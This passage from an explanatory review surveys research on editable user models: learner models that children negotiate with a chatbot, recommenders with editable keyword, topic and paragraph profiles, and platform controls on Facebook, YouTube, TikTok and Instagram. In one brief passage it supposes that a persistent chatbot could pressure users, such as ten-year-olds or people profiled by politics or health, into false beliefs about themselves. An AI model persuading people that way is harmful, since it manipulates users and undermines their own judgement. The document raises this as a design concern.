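new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × result

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much the latest answer counts. For example, if α is 0.3, a child at 0.5 rises to 0.65 after one correct answer and to about 0.76 after a second. The same rule applied to the child's restated confidence. Children saw both numbers as smiley faces at one of four levels: low, moderate, good or high.

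Kerly and Bull divided the children into two groups of matched ability. Both groups answered questions, saw the two sets of faces and could revise their own confidence. Only one group had a chatbot, which pointed out disagreements and offered ways to settle them. In one exchange, a child had moderate confidence about evaporation, but the program's estimate was low. The child asked why, and the chatbot explained that three of their four answers were wrong. The child asked for more questions and got two right, and the program raised its estimate to good. The chatbot then suggested reconsidering, and the child also raised their confidence to good.

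Kerly and Bull measured how well the children judged themselves by adding up the gaps between the two numbers across the six topics. Across all 25 children, the average total fell from 1.74 to 0.82. Both groups improved, and the group with the chatbot improved more on every measure of disagreement.

| Average per child | Looking only | Looking and negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the total gap between the two numbers | 0.45 | 1.35 |
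| Fall in the number of topics (out of six) with different levels | 1.5 | 3.15 |
| Questions answered | 51 | 35 |

Some children who could only view their learner model ended further from the program's estimate than they had started, but none of the children with the chatbot did. The chatbot group also answered fewer questions, so extra practice can't explain the difference.

The result is good evidence that discussion brings a child's and a program's estimates into agreement, but estimates can agree without being accurate. The children could change their own confidence but couldn't overrule the program's estimate, which changed only when they answered questions. Some ten-year-olds may give in when a chatbot keeps telling them that "we still need to resolve this difference." Kerly and Bull weren't sure whether the content of the discussion had helped or the chatbot had simply kept the children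 interested.

Students who give in to the system's estimate of what they know come to little harm when that estimate is based on a fair number of science questions. The same method would be worrying in an assistant that had inferred someone's politics or health from a few messages, because a persistent chatbot might talk them into a false belief about themselves.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether negotiating works better than editing, because no group could overwrite the program's estimate. Britland's students could, but they were adults studying a different subject with a different kind of model, so we can't compare the two sets of results directly.

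### Who should have the last word

Designers have tried several ways to handle cases in which the student and the system cannot agree about the learner model. A system called Mr Collins kept both views. Another, xOLM, let the student's challenge stand. EER-Tutor, which teaches database design, used persuasion, including a question for the student to answer. EI-OSM left the decision to a teacher.

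Mabbott and Bull (2006), in *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, let students edit their learner model directly, try to persuade the program to change it, or negotiate. Many were less comfortable with direct control than with arrangements in which the system had the final say. According to Britland, some wanted the option to edit, while others saw the model as an assessment and thought changing it would be cheating.

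Four of Britland's own students disliked being able to change the model without being challenged. One said, "if kept changing it I wouldn't know what I'd already understood". All five pupils Long and Aleven interviewed had disagreed with their skill bars at times, but none wanted to choose their own problems, and one said people would pick the easy ones.

The preference for a program with the final say makes sense when the model is a measurement, because a score that students can set themselves no longer measures what they know. So the preference probably carries over to entries that people want an outside opinion on, such as how good their French is, and not to the rest of a profile.

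### Whether open learner models help students learn

Most of the evidence on learning comes from models that students could see but not edit. Long and Aleven summarise three such studies. Mitrovic and Martin added skill bars to a program that teaches the database language SQL, and found that students, especially weaker ones, learned more and judged their own knowledge better. Arroyo and colleagues showed students simple statistics about their recent performance, along with study tips. These students learned more than those without the display, but the tips alone had no effect. Walonoski and Heffernan displayed a graph that made it obvious when students were "gaming the system", or exploiting the software to get through without learning. Students then gamed the system less but didn't learn significantly more.

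Even here, the display may not account for the whole effect. Tacoma and colleagues point out that Mitrovic and Martin's software also monitored which tasks students chose and gave them feedback on their choices.

In the Dutch statistics course, students who looked at more of their models got better exam grades. The time they spent on the exercises explained 13% of the variation in grades, and how much they used the models explained about another 5%. But students who looked most also worked longest, averaging 9.6 hours, compared with 5.3 for those who looked least. Even after taking hours into account, they may also have been better organised or more motivated, and Tacoma and colleagues say they can't show cause and effect.

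Reviews of the field don't isolate the effect of editing either. *Open Learner Models and Learning Analytics Dashboards* (Bodily, Kay and colleagues, 2018) examined 107 open learner models and found that 39% took input from the user. About three-quarters of the papers reported an evaluation, but that count included usability tests and opinion surveys as well as controlled experiments.

Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues (2026), in *Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education*, reviewed 26 more studies, most of them short. They describe editable models favorably, associating them with initiative, ownership and persistence, but warn that students need support to avoid misjudging themselves or becoming overconfident. The review groups findings by theme and doesn't calculate an average effect. It also included only studies that combined an open learner model with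 a teaching strategy, such as goal-setting, so it is hard to know what the model itself contributed.

Their examples of editable models are portfolios, goal-setting tools, and pages where students report their own progress. Good results from letting students write a goal such as "I want to finish the statistics module by June" are only weak evidence about the effects of letting them overwrite a test result.

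So seeing a model can probably help students learn, and discussing it can bring their view of themselves closer to the program's. None of these experiments shows that students learn more when they can also edit the model. We also shouldn't expect the benefit of seeing a model to carry over fully to assistants. A student who sees a low rating for fractions learns what to practise, but Carol already knows that she "teaches chemistry at a secondary school". The page is useful to her mainly because she can correct its mistakes.

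### What a test score can settle

The studies that measured whether people's views or edits were right are small. The Britland study had 20 students in one sitting, and the Kerly and Bull study had 25 children over two hours. The larger studies, with 113, 135 and 599 students, recorded how often people looked at a model or changed it, but didn't plant errors to test whether anyone would catch them.

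These experiments also all treat test scores as the truth, but a score is only a fair approximation of what a student knows. Students sometimes guess, and Britland mentions that a student who got lucky on a run of questions may want to lower the model's estimate of their knowledge. In that case, the edit corrects an error in the score. Students also forget things, or learn in Tuesday's lecture what they got wrong on Monday.

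Persuasion and negotiation are workable in a classroom because students can be tested again when they dispute a score. A quiz can't settle a dispute about a personal fact, such as whether Carol eats meat. Learner models deal almost entirely with judgements of ability, so the classroom results justify caution about letting users rate their own expertise, but they probably understate how well it would work to let users correct everything else.

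## Recommender experiments with profiles that people can edit

Editing should work better in a recommender than in a learner model, because people know more about what they want to read or hear than about how well they understand C. Experiments with real users have given mixed results. Editable profiles made news recommendations worse in one study. In another, the users were researchers, and editing their profiles improved the papers recommended to them. In a third, people were happier with a music recommender when they could edit their profiles, but they rated the recommended artists about the same. Newer systems describe each user in a paragraph, and editing it usually changes the recommendations, but their designers tested this with edits that language models wrote.

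### From behaviour to a profile

A recommender starts with a record of what each person has watched, bought, read or rated. The standard approach, *collaborative filtering*, looks for patterns across many people's records. A common version compresses each record into a vector and learns to predict from it which items the person likes. People with similar records get similar vectors, so the system can recommend a film to one of them because the others liked it, without any description of the film.

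Even a programmer couldn't usefully edit such a vector by hand. Changing its fortieth number from 0.3 to 0.7 might bring the user more westerns or fewer, and the programmer couldn't tell which in advance.

Users can edit one part of a profile written as a list of topics or a paragraph and leave the rest unchanged. But the system must convert the edited words into numbers before ranking items, so an edit may not have the effect the user expects.

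### Ten students and a list of keywords

In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) tested YourNews, a personalised news site that built each user's profile from single words. The site gave a word more weight if it was prominent in the stories the user had opened and rare elsewhere. It kept the 100 words with the most weight and recommended new stories that matched them. Users saw these words beside the news, with the heaviest in the largest type. They could remove a word with one click or type in a new one, and the site re-sorted the stories immediately.

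Ahn and colleagues included the instant re-sorting because they hoped that people who saw the effect of their changes immediately would learn from their mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Waern (2004), users improved poor or incomplete news profiles but typically damaged good ones, and they had to wait for the next batch of news to see what their changes had done.

Ten graduate students acted as analysts collecting news on school shootings and contaminated food. Each student used the site with the editable profile for one subject and with the profile hidden for the other. Three annotators rated the relevance of the 456 stories that came up.

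The editable profile did worse than the hidden one. In the second of two sessions, an average of 71% of the top stories were relevant when the ten students used the editable profile, compared with more than 90% when the profile was hidden. With the editable profile, 75% of the items the students collected for their reports were relevant, compared with 87% with the hidden one, and the reports covered fewer of the main events.

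Two students left their profiles unchanged, and 94% and 100% of their top stories were relevant. The student who made the most changes, adding one word and removing 15, got only 30%. Students who edited more tended to get worse recommendations, and removing a word seemed to do about four times as much harm as adding one. The fourfold estimate is unreliable because it is the weighting that best fitted five students on each subject.

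It is also unclear whether editing made the recommendations worse, since people with bad recommendations have more reason to edit. But when the student who edited the most worked on the other subject, with the profile hidden, 95% of the top stories were relevant, so the student wasn't simply bad at using the site.

The way the researchers measured success may explain some of the harm. Students wanted fresh information in the second session, but the site kept putting stories they had already read at the top. Ahn and colleagues suspect that students made some edits to push those stories down. A student who had read enough about spinach might remove "spinach" from the profile, and the annotators would then count the missing spinach stories as a loss. This can't explain all of the harm, because the students' own reports also missed more of the main events.

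The students don't seem to have noticed the problem. Ahn and colleagues report that the overall experience was slightly better with the editable version, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the scale printed in the paper runs in the opposite direction from how they interpret it. In interviews, many students said they felt more in control but had expected their edits to have more effect. *NewsMe* (Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, 2007), a second study of an editable news profile, also concluded that such editing needs caution.

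### Control over whose taste counts

*Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger experiment, in which the main outcome was feeling in control. In it, 267 Facebook users in the United States tried a program that recommended musicians their friends liked. The program weighted each friend by how much their musical likes overlapped with the user's, then scored each artist by adding up the weights of the friends who liked that artist. If Ann has a weight of 0.6 and Ben 0.3, an artist they both like scores 0.9, and one that only Ben likes scores 0.3. If the user raises Ben's weight to 0.7, artists that only Ben likes overtake those that only Ann likes.

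One group of participants adjusted the weights assigned to their friends before seeing any recommendations, another adjusted the weights assigned to artists they had liked, and a third adjusted nothing. Half of the participants then saw only a list of ten artists, and the rest saw a diagram that linked each recommendation to the friends and likes it was based on.

Both kinds of control and the diagram made the program easier to understand. People who understood it better felt more in control, had a higher opinion of the recommendations and were more satisfied. The diagram raised satisfaction by about 0.4 standard deviations.

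Ratings of the recommended artists differed little between groups. On a five-star scale, people with no control gave an average of 3.27, those who had adjusted artists 3.15 and those who had adjusted friends 3.38. So changing the weights of their own likes, if anything, slightly lowered people's ratings. The diagram didn't affect which artists the program chose, so it can only have changed how people saw the recommendations.

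Knijnenburg and colleagues told participants to adjust the weights whether or not the weights were wrong. They studied inspecting and editing separately to measure the effect of each, and left for later work whether people could find and correct mistakes by doing both together.

### Researchers and their reading lists

The clearest success came from a profile made of research topics. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) describes LACE, a system that picks phrases, such as "sentiment analysis", to describe a person's papers. It matches each sentence in the papers to the phrases that fit it best, then represents each topic by an average of the matching sentences. "Sentiment analysis" therefore stands for the particular work on that subject in that person's papers. If the person renames or deletes a topic, LACE matches the sentences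 again and produces a new ranking.

Twenty computer science researchers took part. Each supplied a few papers or authors of interest, and the experimenters expanded these to between 20 and 25 papers, partly by adding random references. They wanted some additions to be unwelcome so that participants would have something to fix. Participants first corrected the list of topics and then saw 30 recommended papers. They could then get new recommendations by asking for more or less of a topic or by editing the list again.

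Mysore and colleagues scored each set of recommendations by which papers the participant saved to read. Their measure, NDCG, gives more credit for saved papers nearer the top of the list. A saved paper earns 1 point in first place, 1/2 in third place and 1/3 in seventh place. The score is the total as a percentage of the highest possible total. As people adjusted their profiles, the score rose from 51 to 75 for the top five papers and from 72 to 86 for the top 20.

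Participants also tried a second system with no topic list, in which they could only include or exclude whole papers from the starting set. It improved almost as much, from 48 to 68 for the top five, and the difference in gains wasn't statistically significant. So the experiment shows that people can steer a recommender well, but not that a readable profile helps them do it.

It also provides little evidence about correcting errors. Participants had each deleted about five topics and added about one before they saw the first recommendations, so the starting score already includes any benefit from those corrections. The later gains came mostly from selecting topics. On average, participants then made 7.2 selections and added only 0.7 topics.

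Even so, the corrections give a rare estimate of how often a profile is wrong. Participants judged that 74% of the topics belonged in their profiles and that the rest were wrong or redundant. With a quarter of the entries wrong, editing makes a profile more accurate as long as the share of wrong entries that people fix is more than about three times the share of right entries they spoil. If only 5% of the entries were wrong, that ratio would have to be more than 19 to 1.

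### Why the results differ

| | Ahn and colleagues | Knijnenburg and colleagues | Mysore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could change | Single words | Weights of artists or friends | Research topics |
| Whose interests | Assigned by the experimenters | Their own | Their own |
| Who judged the results | Three annotators | The users, by questionnaire and ratings | The users, by saving papers |
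| Outcome | Worse recommendations | Higher satisfaction, similar ratings | Better recommendations |

The systems' starting points probably help explain why the researchers succeeded where the students failed. Quick feedback can't explain it, because people in both studies saw new recommendations within the session. YourNews was already getting over 90% of its top stories right, so edits had much more room to hurt than to help. LACE's designers had deliberately mixed unwanted papers into the ones it started with. This fits Waern's finding that people repair bad profiles and damage good ones.

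The LACE participants also knew their subject. A natural language processing researcher can judge whether "sentiment analysis" belongs in a reading list, but the students had no special interest in food contamination before the experiment. Someone editing an assistant's profile of them is usually more like the researcher, because the profile is about their own life.

Single words are also harder to judge than topics. If a recipe site listed Carol's interests as "bean", "stock" and "roast", she would struggle to predict what removing "stock" would do. The effect of removing "vegetarian" would be much easier to predict. LACE also relies more on a topic's meaning than on its exact wording. When Mysore and colleagues replaced a topic with a near-synonym in a simulation, the accuracy of the recommendations barely changed.

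But editing single words can sometimes help people. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenemann and Belkin (1996) in which people searched about 15% better when they could see and change the words that the software was adding to their search. Those words applied only to the search in progress, which probably made it easier to tell which ones were useful.

The results could also depend on who judges the recommendations. If Ahn and colleagues had relied on questionnaires alone, the editable version of YourNews would have looked like a modest success. People who have just adjusted a system may also rate its recommendations more highly, and the LACE participants knew which recommendations came after their own changes. An independent judge avoids that bias but can't know what a particular reader wanted, so the strongest design would use both questionnaires and independent judges.

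### How a recommender works from a paragraph

Text-profile recommenders describe the user in ordinary prose instead of a list of words or topics. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* describes UPR, which predicts ratings of films and hotels. *TEARS* (Penaloza, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender for films and books. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes CCBR, which covers films, clothes and music.

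All three start with the user's history. UPR uses written reviews and picks out a key word from each, such as "pool" from a sentence praising a hotel's swimming pool. It then gives each key word a score:

score = strength of feeling × how often the user mentions it × reliability

The last factor lowers the score when there is little evidence. TEARS uses up to 50 of a user's ratings, along with the titles and genres of the rated items. CCBR uses the items themselves. One AI model processes film trailers, photographs of clothes or songs, and writes a short description of each.

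Next, a language model turns this material into a summary. For UPR, it reads up to five reviews for each of the five top-scoring key words and writes a first-person paragraph. One paragraph describes a fan of classic cinema, especially Bergman and Fellini, who has recently come to like films about Elizabeth I. The summaries in TEARS average about 170 words and leave out titles. CCBR doesn't give its models any titles, so the summary can't draw on what a language model learned about a famous film in training.

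UPR's designers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to predict how many stars the user would give a film, based on the paragraph and the film's title. UPR then ranks the films by these predictions.

TEARS and CCBR use a text encoder, a model that converts the paragraph into a vector. During training, they bring this vector closer to the one an ordinary recommender computes from the same user's behaviour, so that the recommender's method of scoring items can also work from the text. CCBR first trains its encoder to predict the mix of genres or other tags in a user's history. This is meant to make the vector depend more on content that matters for films, such as a mention of horror, and less on phrasing.

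The vector is therefore still there, but the user can read and change the text that produces it.

Recommenders with editable profiles needn't be slow. In CCBR, writing a summary takes 10 to 13 seconds on a single high-end processor, but encoding a finished summary and ranking the whole catalogue takes about 0.02 seconds.

### What readability costs in accuracy

A paragraph can't hold everything in a long history, so a recommender that relies on the paragraph alone usually predicts less accurately. The table compares each text-only system with an ordinary recommender on the same data. It compares TEARS with RecVAE, a strong vector-based recommender, and CCBR with the most accurate recommender tested on each dataset. Scores are NDCG, from 0 to 1. Penaloza's team scored the top 20 items and Öncel's the top 100, so scores are comparable only within a row.

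| Data | Ordinary recommender | Text profile only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, MovieLens-1M (Penaloza and colleagues) | 0.264 | 0.253 | 4% |
| Films, Netflix (Penaloza and colleagues) | 0.540 | 0.491 | 9% |
| Books, Goodbooks (Penaloza and colleagues) | 0.176 | 0.153 | 13% |
| Films, MovieLens-20M (Öncel and colleagues) | 0.515 | 0.496 | 4% |
| Clothes, H&M (Öncel and colleagues) | 0.270 | 0.222 | 18% |
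| Songs, Million Song Dataset (Öncel and colleagues) | 0.462 | 0.323 | 30% |

UPR also came close to ordinary recommenders, with typical errors about 2% larger than those of the best system its designers compared it with.

Öncel and colleagues describe CCBR as competitive with ordinary recommenders, which is fair for films but overstated for music, where it scores almost a third lower. A likely reason is that genres and themes are good predictors of which films someone will watch, while few people could explain in a paragraph why they play one dance track and skip the next. Even for films and books, the written summaries may not add much, since Penaloza's team got recommendations that were about as good when they replaced the summaries with counts of each user's genres.

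TEARS gets the lost accuracy back by mixing the text with the user's behaviour. If s is the vector from the summary and h the vector from the history, it ranks items with

z = αs + (1 − α)h

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the text counts, and at α = 0 only the history. With the best setting of α, TEARS slightly beat RecVAE on all three datasets.

Using the old ratings also weakens a user's edits. If an edit moves s by some amount, z moves by only α times that amount, so at α = 0.5 an edit has half its full effect. Penaloza and colleagues found in their tests that recommendations responded more to edits as α rose, but accuracy was highest at an intermediate value. They suggest letting users set α themselves, which seems wise because users who see only the summary can't know that their old ratings still limit the effect of their edits.

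### Edits written by language models

In the editing tests of all three systems, a language model changed the profiles. UPR's test used 200 users whose profiles didn't mention a certain feature, such as comedy, and a model rewrote each profile to say that the user liked it. For every feature tested, the top ten recommendations then included more items with that feature.

Penaloza and colleagues tested a drastic edit and a small one to users' profiles. For the drastic edit, GPT-4 swapped each user's favourite and least favourite genres, and the rankings shifted accordingly. For the small one, it replaced a sentence with a few words about the plot or themes of an item that ranked between 100th and 500th. The item typically rose by tens of places. This shows that the system responds to small edits, but a film that climbs from 300th to 260th is still far below anything a user would see.

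Öncel and colleagues compared CCBR and TEARS on films and found that CCBR responded more strongly to edits. Removing a genre from the summary clearly reduced that genre's share of the top 20 recommendations. Adding a genre worked well for some genres and poorly for others. Drama's share was hard to change in either direction, perhaps because half of the films in the catalogue are labelled as dramas.

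Statements of dislike are less reliable. When UPR's designers changed profiles to say that users no longer liked something, the recommendations changed only slightly, because the model had seen hardly any dislikes in training. Öncel and colleagues changed lines such as "the user enjoys horror" to say that the user dislikes it. The standard version of CCBR did not respond consistently, but a version trained on summaries that included dislikes recommended less of the genre. Users can't tell from a profile page which version they have, so writing "I hate horror" may reduce horror recommendations less than deleting the word would.

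*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a later attempt to reproduce UPR, raises a more basic doubt about how much the profiles tailor predictions to particular items. The profile accounted for almost half of the variation in predicted ratings, but mostly because some profiles led to higher predictions than others for every item. Matches between particular profiles and particular items accounted for only 4% of the variation when the model was given only item titles, and 16% when it was also given descriptions. Editing a profile raised the predicted ratings by the same amount in all three groups of items tested.

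If adding "likes comedies" raises the prediction for every film by 0.2, comedies don't move up the list. This is hard to reconcile with the original result, in which the order did change. The small part of the effect that varies between items could explain some reordering, but it is safer to conclude that UPR follows edits only weakly. A designer should check that an edit changes the right recommendations and leaves the others unchanged.

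The tests may also be too easy. *SteerEval* argues that existing benchmarks miss the richer kinds of control people would want from a written profile, such as avoiding films that contain a personal trigger. Most of the CCBR tests involve broad labels like "horror", which a recommender can learn from thousands of examples. It has far fewer examples to learn from if someone wants to avoid films in which a dog dies.

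### What people do with an edit box

These simulated edits can't show whether people would make good changes, because the researchers chose each change and counted any movement in that direction as success. YourNews would probably have passed such a test. The student who edited their profile the most removed 15 words, and YourNews dropped all of them and re-sorted the stories each time, but the student still ended up with mostly irrelevant news.

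Language models also edit more neatly than most people would. In the CCBR tests, the model changed one attribute at a time and was told to leave everything else alone. Two other models judged that it had done so in more than 98% of the clothing profiles they checked. A person might write vaguely, such as "more fun stuff", or add a line that contradicts another.

UPR involved people only as readers of the profiles. Five master's students each judged 50 profiles from each dataset and found about nine in ten relevant to the reviews they were based on. Because the profiles described strangers, the students could check them against the reviews but not against the person.

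There is some evidence that people can describe their own tastes well enough to improve recommendations. In a study by Sanner and colleagues (2023), crowd workers described what they liked, and a language model used these descriptions to recommend items about as well as standard methods that had only a few ratings to work with. However, writing a description from scratch is a different task from finding a mistake in one that someone else wrote.

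People who can't put their taste into words could edit their profiles by adding examples. Öncel and colleagues simulated this by taking films that were new to CCBR and adding them to a user's history. The system described the films from their trailers and rewrote the user's summary, and the recommendations shifted about as much as after a direct edit to the summary. A music fan could upload three songs and then check whether the new summary fit their taste.

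When adjusting their recommendations, the 20 researchers who used LACE selected from the list ten times as often as they typed in a topic. If users of text profiles behave the same way, many will not type anything in an empty edit box, and they would probably make more use of a few suggested changes beside each sentence.

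## How people use the profile pages and controls of large platforms

In the recommender experiments, researchers showed people a profile and asked them to work on it, but on a live platform the profile sits behind a settings menu and nobody mentions it. Advertising profiles are the nearest thing we have to a long field trial of editable user models. Google has let people see and change the interests it uses to choose their ads since 2011, and Facebook has a similar page, but most people have never opened their profile.

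### Who knows that the page exists

In September 2018, Pew Research Center began asking a representative sample of American Facebook users to log in and find the page listing the categories Facebook had put them in. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) reports that 74% of the 963 people had not known the list existed, while 12% said they had.

In the earlier illustration, where half of users looked, about 13% of errors led to a better result. If only 12% look and the other steps stay the same, the figure falls to about 3%.

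Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, asked 138 people in the United States and 82 students in Pakistan about the profile pages run by Google and Facebook. Depending on the country and the page, 48% to 68% had never heard of the page and 72% to 91% had never visited it. More than 90% had never heard of BlueKai or eXelate, two data brokers that ran similar pages.

Some people who want to use these controls don't because they can't find them. *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms* (2024) describes a study by Hsu and colleagues (2020) in which people struggled to locate their feed settings, but 94% changed at least one setting once they had found them. Many also misunderstood what the settings did. Participants in a study of settings may feel they ought to change one, so 94% is probably close to the highest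 share to expect outside a study.

### How accurate people found their profiles

In the Pew survey, 59% of respondents said Facebook's list described them accurately, and 27% said it did not. Only 13% chose "very accurately". Facebook had also given about half of the respondents a political label, and 73% of those people agreed with it. Self-described moderates were the most likely to disagree.

Bashir's team got much less favorable results by asking about one interest at a time. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the interests that Google, Facebook and the two data brokers had listed for them. The extension then picked 20 of these at random, leaving out BlueKai's for technical reasons, and participants rated how relevant each one was. They were strongly interested in only 27% of them.

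Both results can be right. Carol would probably call her five-line profile "somewhat accurate", even though two lines are false and another is out of date. The studies also used different parts of Facebook. Pew sent people to a page of categories, where a third of them found 21 or more entries. The browser extension collected a separate list of interests, which averaged 524 per person. An entry that isn't strongly relevant may also still be true, since someone can be mildly interested in golf.

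A list of 524 interests is hardly practical to edit, since checking it at five seconds an entry would take about 44 minutes. One of the ten most common entries was "Entre Rios Province", which is in Argentina, although the participants lived in Pakistan and the United States.

Of the US participants, 17% said they had edited their interests on Google and Facebook. Their profiles were no more relevant than those of the Pakistani students, none of whom had edited anything. Bashir and colleagues suggest that people may have exaggerated how much they edited, changed only a little, or had new irrelevant interests added later. As with YourNews, people with especially bad profiles may also have edited more. If so, editing could have helped a lot and still left these profiles no better than average. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to record profiles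 before and after editing, or prompt a random subset of people to edit.

People care about more than accuracy. Hitlin and colleagues found that 48% of users who considered Facebook's list about them accurate were uncomfortable that the company had made it, compared with 78% of those who considered it inaccurate. Someone who is uncomfortable with an accurate list may want to delete a line because it is true, as Carol does with the line about her antidepressant.

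### What the pages left out

Someone who checked every line of their settings page could still miss an inference that affected their ads. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, tested Google's page with automated browsers. They sent some of the browsers to websites about substance abuse and compared their ads with those shown to the rest. The two groups were shown different ads even though their settings pages were the same. Google's policy was not to target ads by health. Bashir and colleagues cite another audit, led by Wills, that also found ads that matched interests the page didn't list.

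The settings did have some effect, and it wasn't always welcome. When the researchers set a browser's gender to female, it received an ad related to high-paying jobs less often than when they set it to male. They couldn't tell whether Google or the advertisers had caused the difference. This is a real-world parallel to the chatbot that stopped mentioning direct flights to Hawaii, since in both cases the system followed the setting and left the user worse off.

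Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, tested Facebook's ad explanations by running their own ad campaigns. They compared the targeting they had chosen with the reason Facebook gave users who clicked "Why am I seeing this?" The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Quartz reported that an explanation could name a location even when the researchers had not specified one. The team also found attributes missing from Facebook's Ad Preferences page.

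The companies may have closed these gaps since. The method is still useful because it compares a page with what the system does, instead of asking users whether the page looks complete. Researchers can also use it on the memory pages of assistants.

### Whether YouTube's buttons change what it recommends

Social feeds have a second kind of control, the feedback button, which changes the user model without showing it. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* (2022) describes an experiment on four of YouTube's feedback buttons. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube the signal from one of its own four buttons, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested". In a control group it sent nothing, and the sixth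 group had no extra button.

The researchers paired each video that a person rejected with the videos that YouTube recommended to them afterwards. Research assistants judged about 44,000 of these pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Because the control group's button did nothing, the difference in the rate of bad recommendations between that group and the others is the effect of the feedback that the other groups' buttons sent to YouTube.

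| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* found that "Not interested" stopped 11 of every 100 similar videos that would otherwise have appeared. Its figures are strong evidence that the buttons have an effect, though a small one for most of them. Random assignment rules out the problem with Bashir's editors, because people in every group had the same reasons to press the button.

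The researchers define failure strictly, though. Someone who rejects a video of dead soldiers in Ukraine may still want news about the war. A YouTube spokeswoman said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", partly to avoid echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. That is a fair defence of "Not interested", but a weaker one of "Don't recommend channel", which has a plain meaning. After people used it, the rejected channel's share of recommendations fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%, when most users would expect zero. Some people may have returned to the channel through a search, but Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes this as unlikely to explain every case.

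### The same button on TikTok

"Not Interested" had a far larger effect in a recent test of TikTok. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, 2026) ran automated accounts that watched cooking videos until such videos filled much of their feeds. They then copied the accounts' viewing histories to new accounts to test different behaviours from the same starting point. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". The last figure was about what an account with no history would see.

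The TikTok and YouTube studies used different measures, and they also differ in how much effort went into rejecting videos. The automated TikTok accounts rejected every cooking video they were shown, while the YouTube volunteers who rejected anything rejected about five videos each over as much as seven months. Real people behave more like the volunteers, so the TikTok result is best read as what the button can do for someone who presses it on every unwanted video. TikTok users also have to find the button first, by opening the "Share" menu or holding a finger on the video.

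Kaplan's team then had some accounts go back to watching the topic. Among accounts that had only skipped it, the topic returned in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. It returned less often, but still in some runs, for accounts that had used "Not Interested".

This is reasonable for cooking, because people's tastes change and a feed should adapt. A person trying to give up betting would want the opposite. They pressed the button to hold themselves to a decision, and they need it to work when they start watching again. A recommender that learns from viewing can't distinguish these two cases unless people can mark a rejection as lasting.

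### How few people use the controls

Platforms rarely publish how many people use such controls. One of the few figures comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which collects reports from people who work on ranking systems. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users used controls such as "see less" or topic selection. Placing the control on each item, or prompting people at certain moments, could increase use. One platform increased use by as much as tenfold.

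Participants in the YouTube experiment also gave more feedback when the button was easier to use. Those with the extra one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own menus. A few very active people made those averages unreliable, but among participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, a statistically significant difference.

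Even then, most volunteers did not use the button, although they had installed the extension to help study unwanted recommendations. If the six groups were about equal in size, nearly 19,000 volunteers had the button, and about a third of them (6,147) rejected at least one video.

A control that few people use can still be valuable. A few percent of a billion users is tens of millions of people, and some may have pressing reasons to use it, such as avoiding videos about eating disorders. But a platform can't rely on edits to keep most people's profiles accurate if few people make them.

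### Instagram's list of topics

Instagram now has something closer to a text profile, a page called "Your Algorithm" that lists topics the system has inferred a person likes. The person can remove topics, add new ones and name things they want to see less of. According to Social Media Today, Instagram began testing the page for Reels, its short videos, in October 2025. It extended the page to Explore in April 2026 and then announced it for the main feed. Meta, which owns Instagram, also lists a control called "Dear Algo" that lets people state their preferences directly.

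In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added snowboarding on Instagram's page for personalizing Reels and was surprised at how quickly the feed seemed to adjust, though Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. This is one person's impression, and nobody has tested the page as thoroughly as YouTube's buttons have been.

Instagram chose which parts of the feed people can edit. They can change topics, such as replacing skiing with pottery, but they can't ask for fewer ads. They also can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). For many users, the balance between friends, strangers and ads probably matters more than the choice of topics. In June 2026, Instagram was testing a shortcut that opened the page for editing topics when users dragged the home screen down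 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*). Judging by other platforms, this shortcut could increase use of the page more than any improvement to the list of topics.

### A choice that keeps resetting

A platform can also apply a user's choice and then reset it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in 2025 because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. An Amsterdam court ruled in October 2025 that making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue", and ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

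Meta had argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them in three months, although about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

On YouTube the setting lasts, but according to a complaint filed by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, people who turn off profiling get a blank screen and lose their watch history. Few people would accept these drawbacks, so the number who turn profiling off would be a poor measure of how many want a feed without it.

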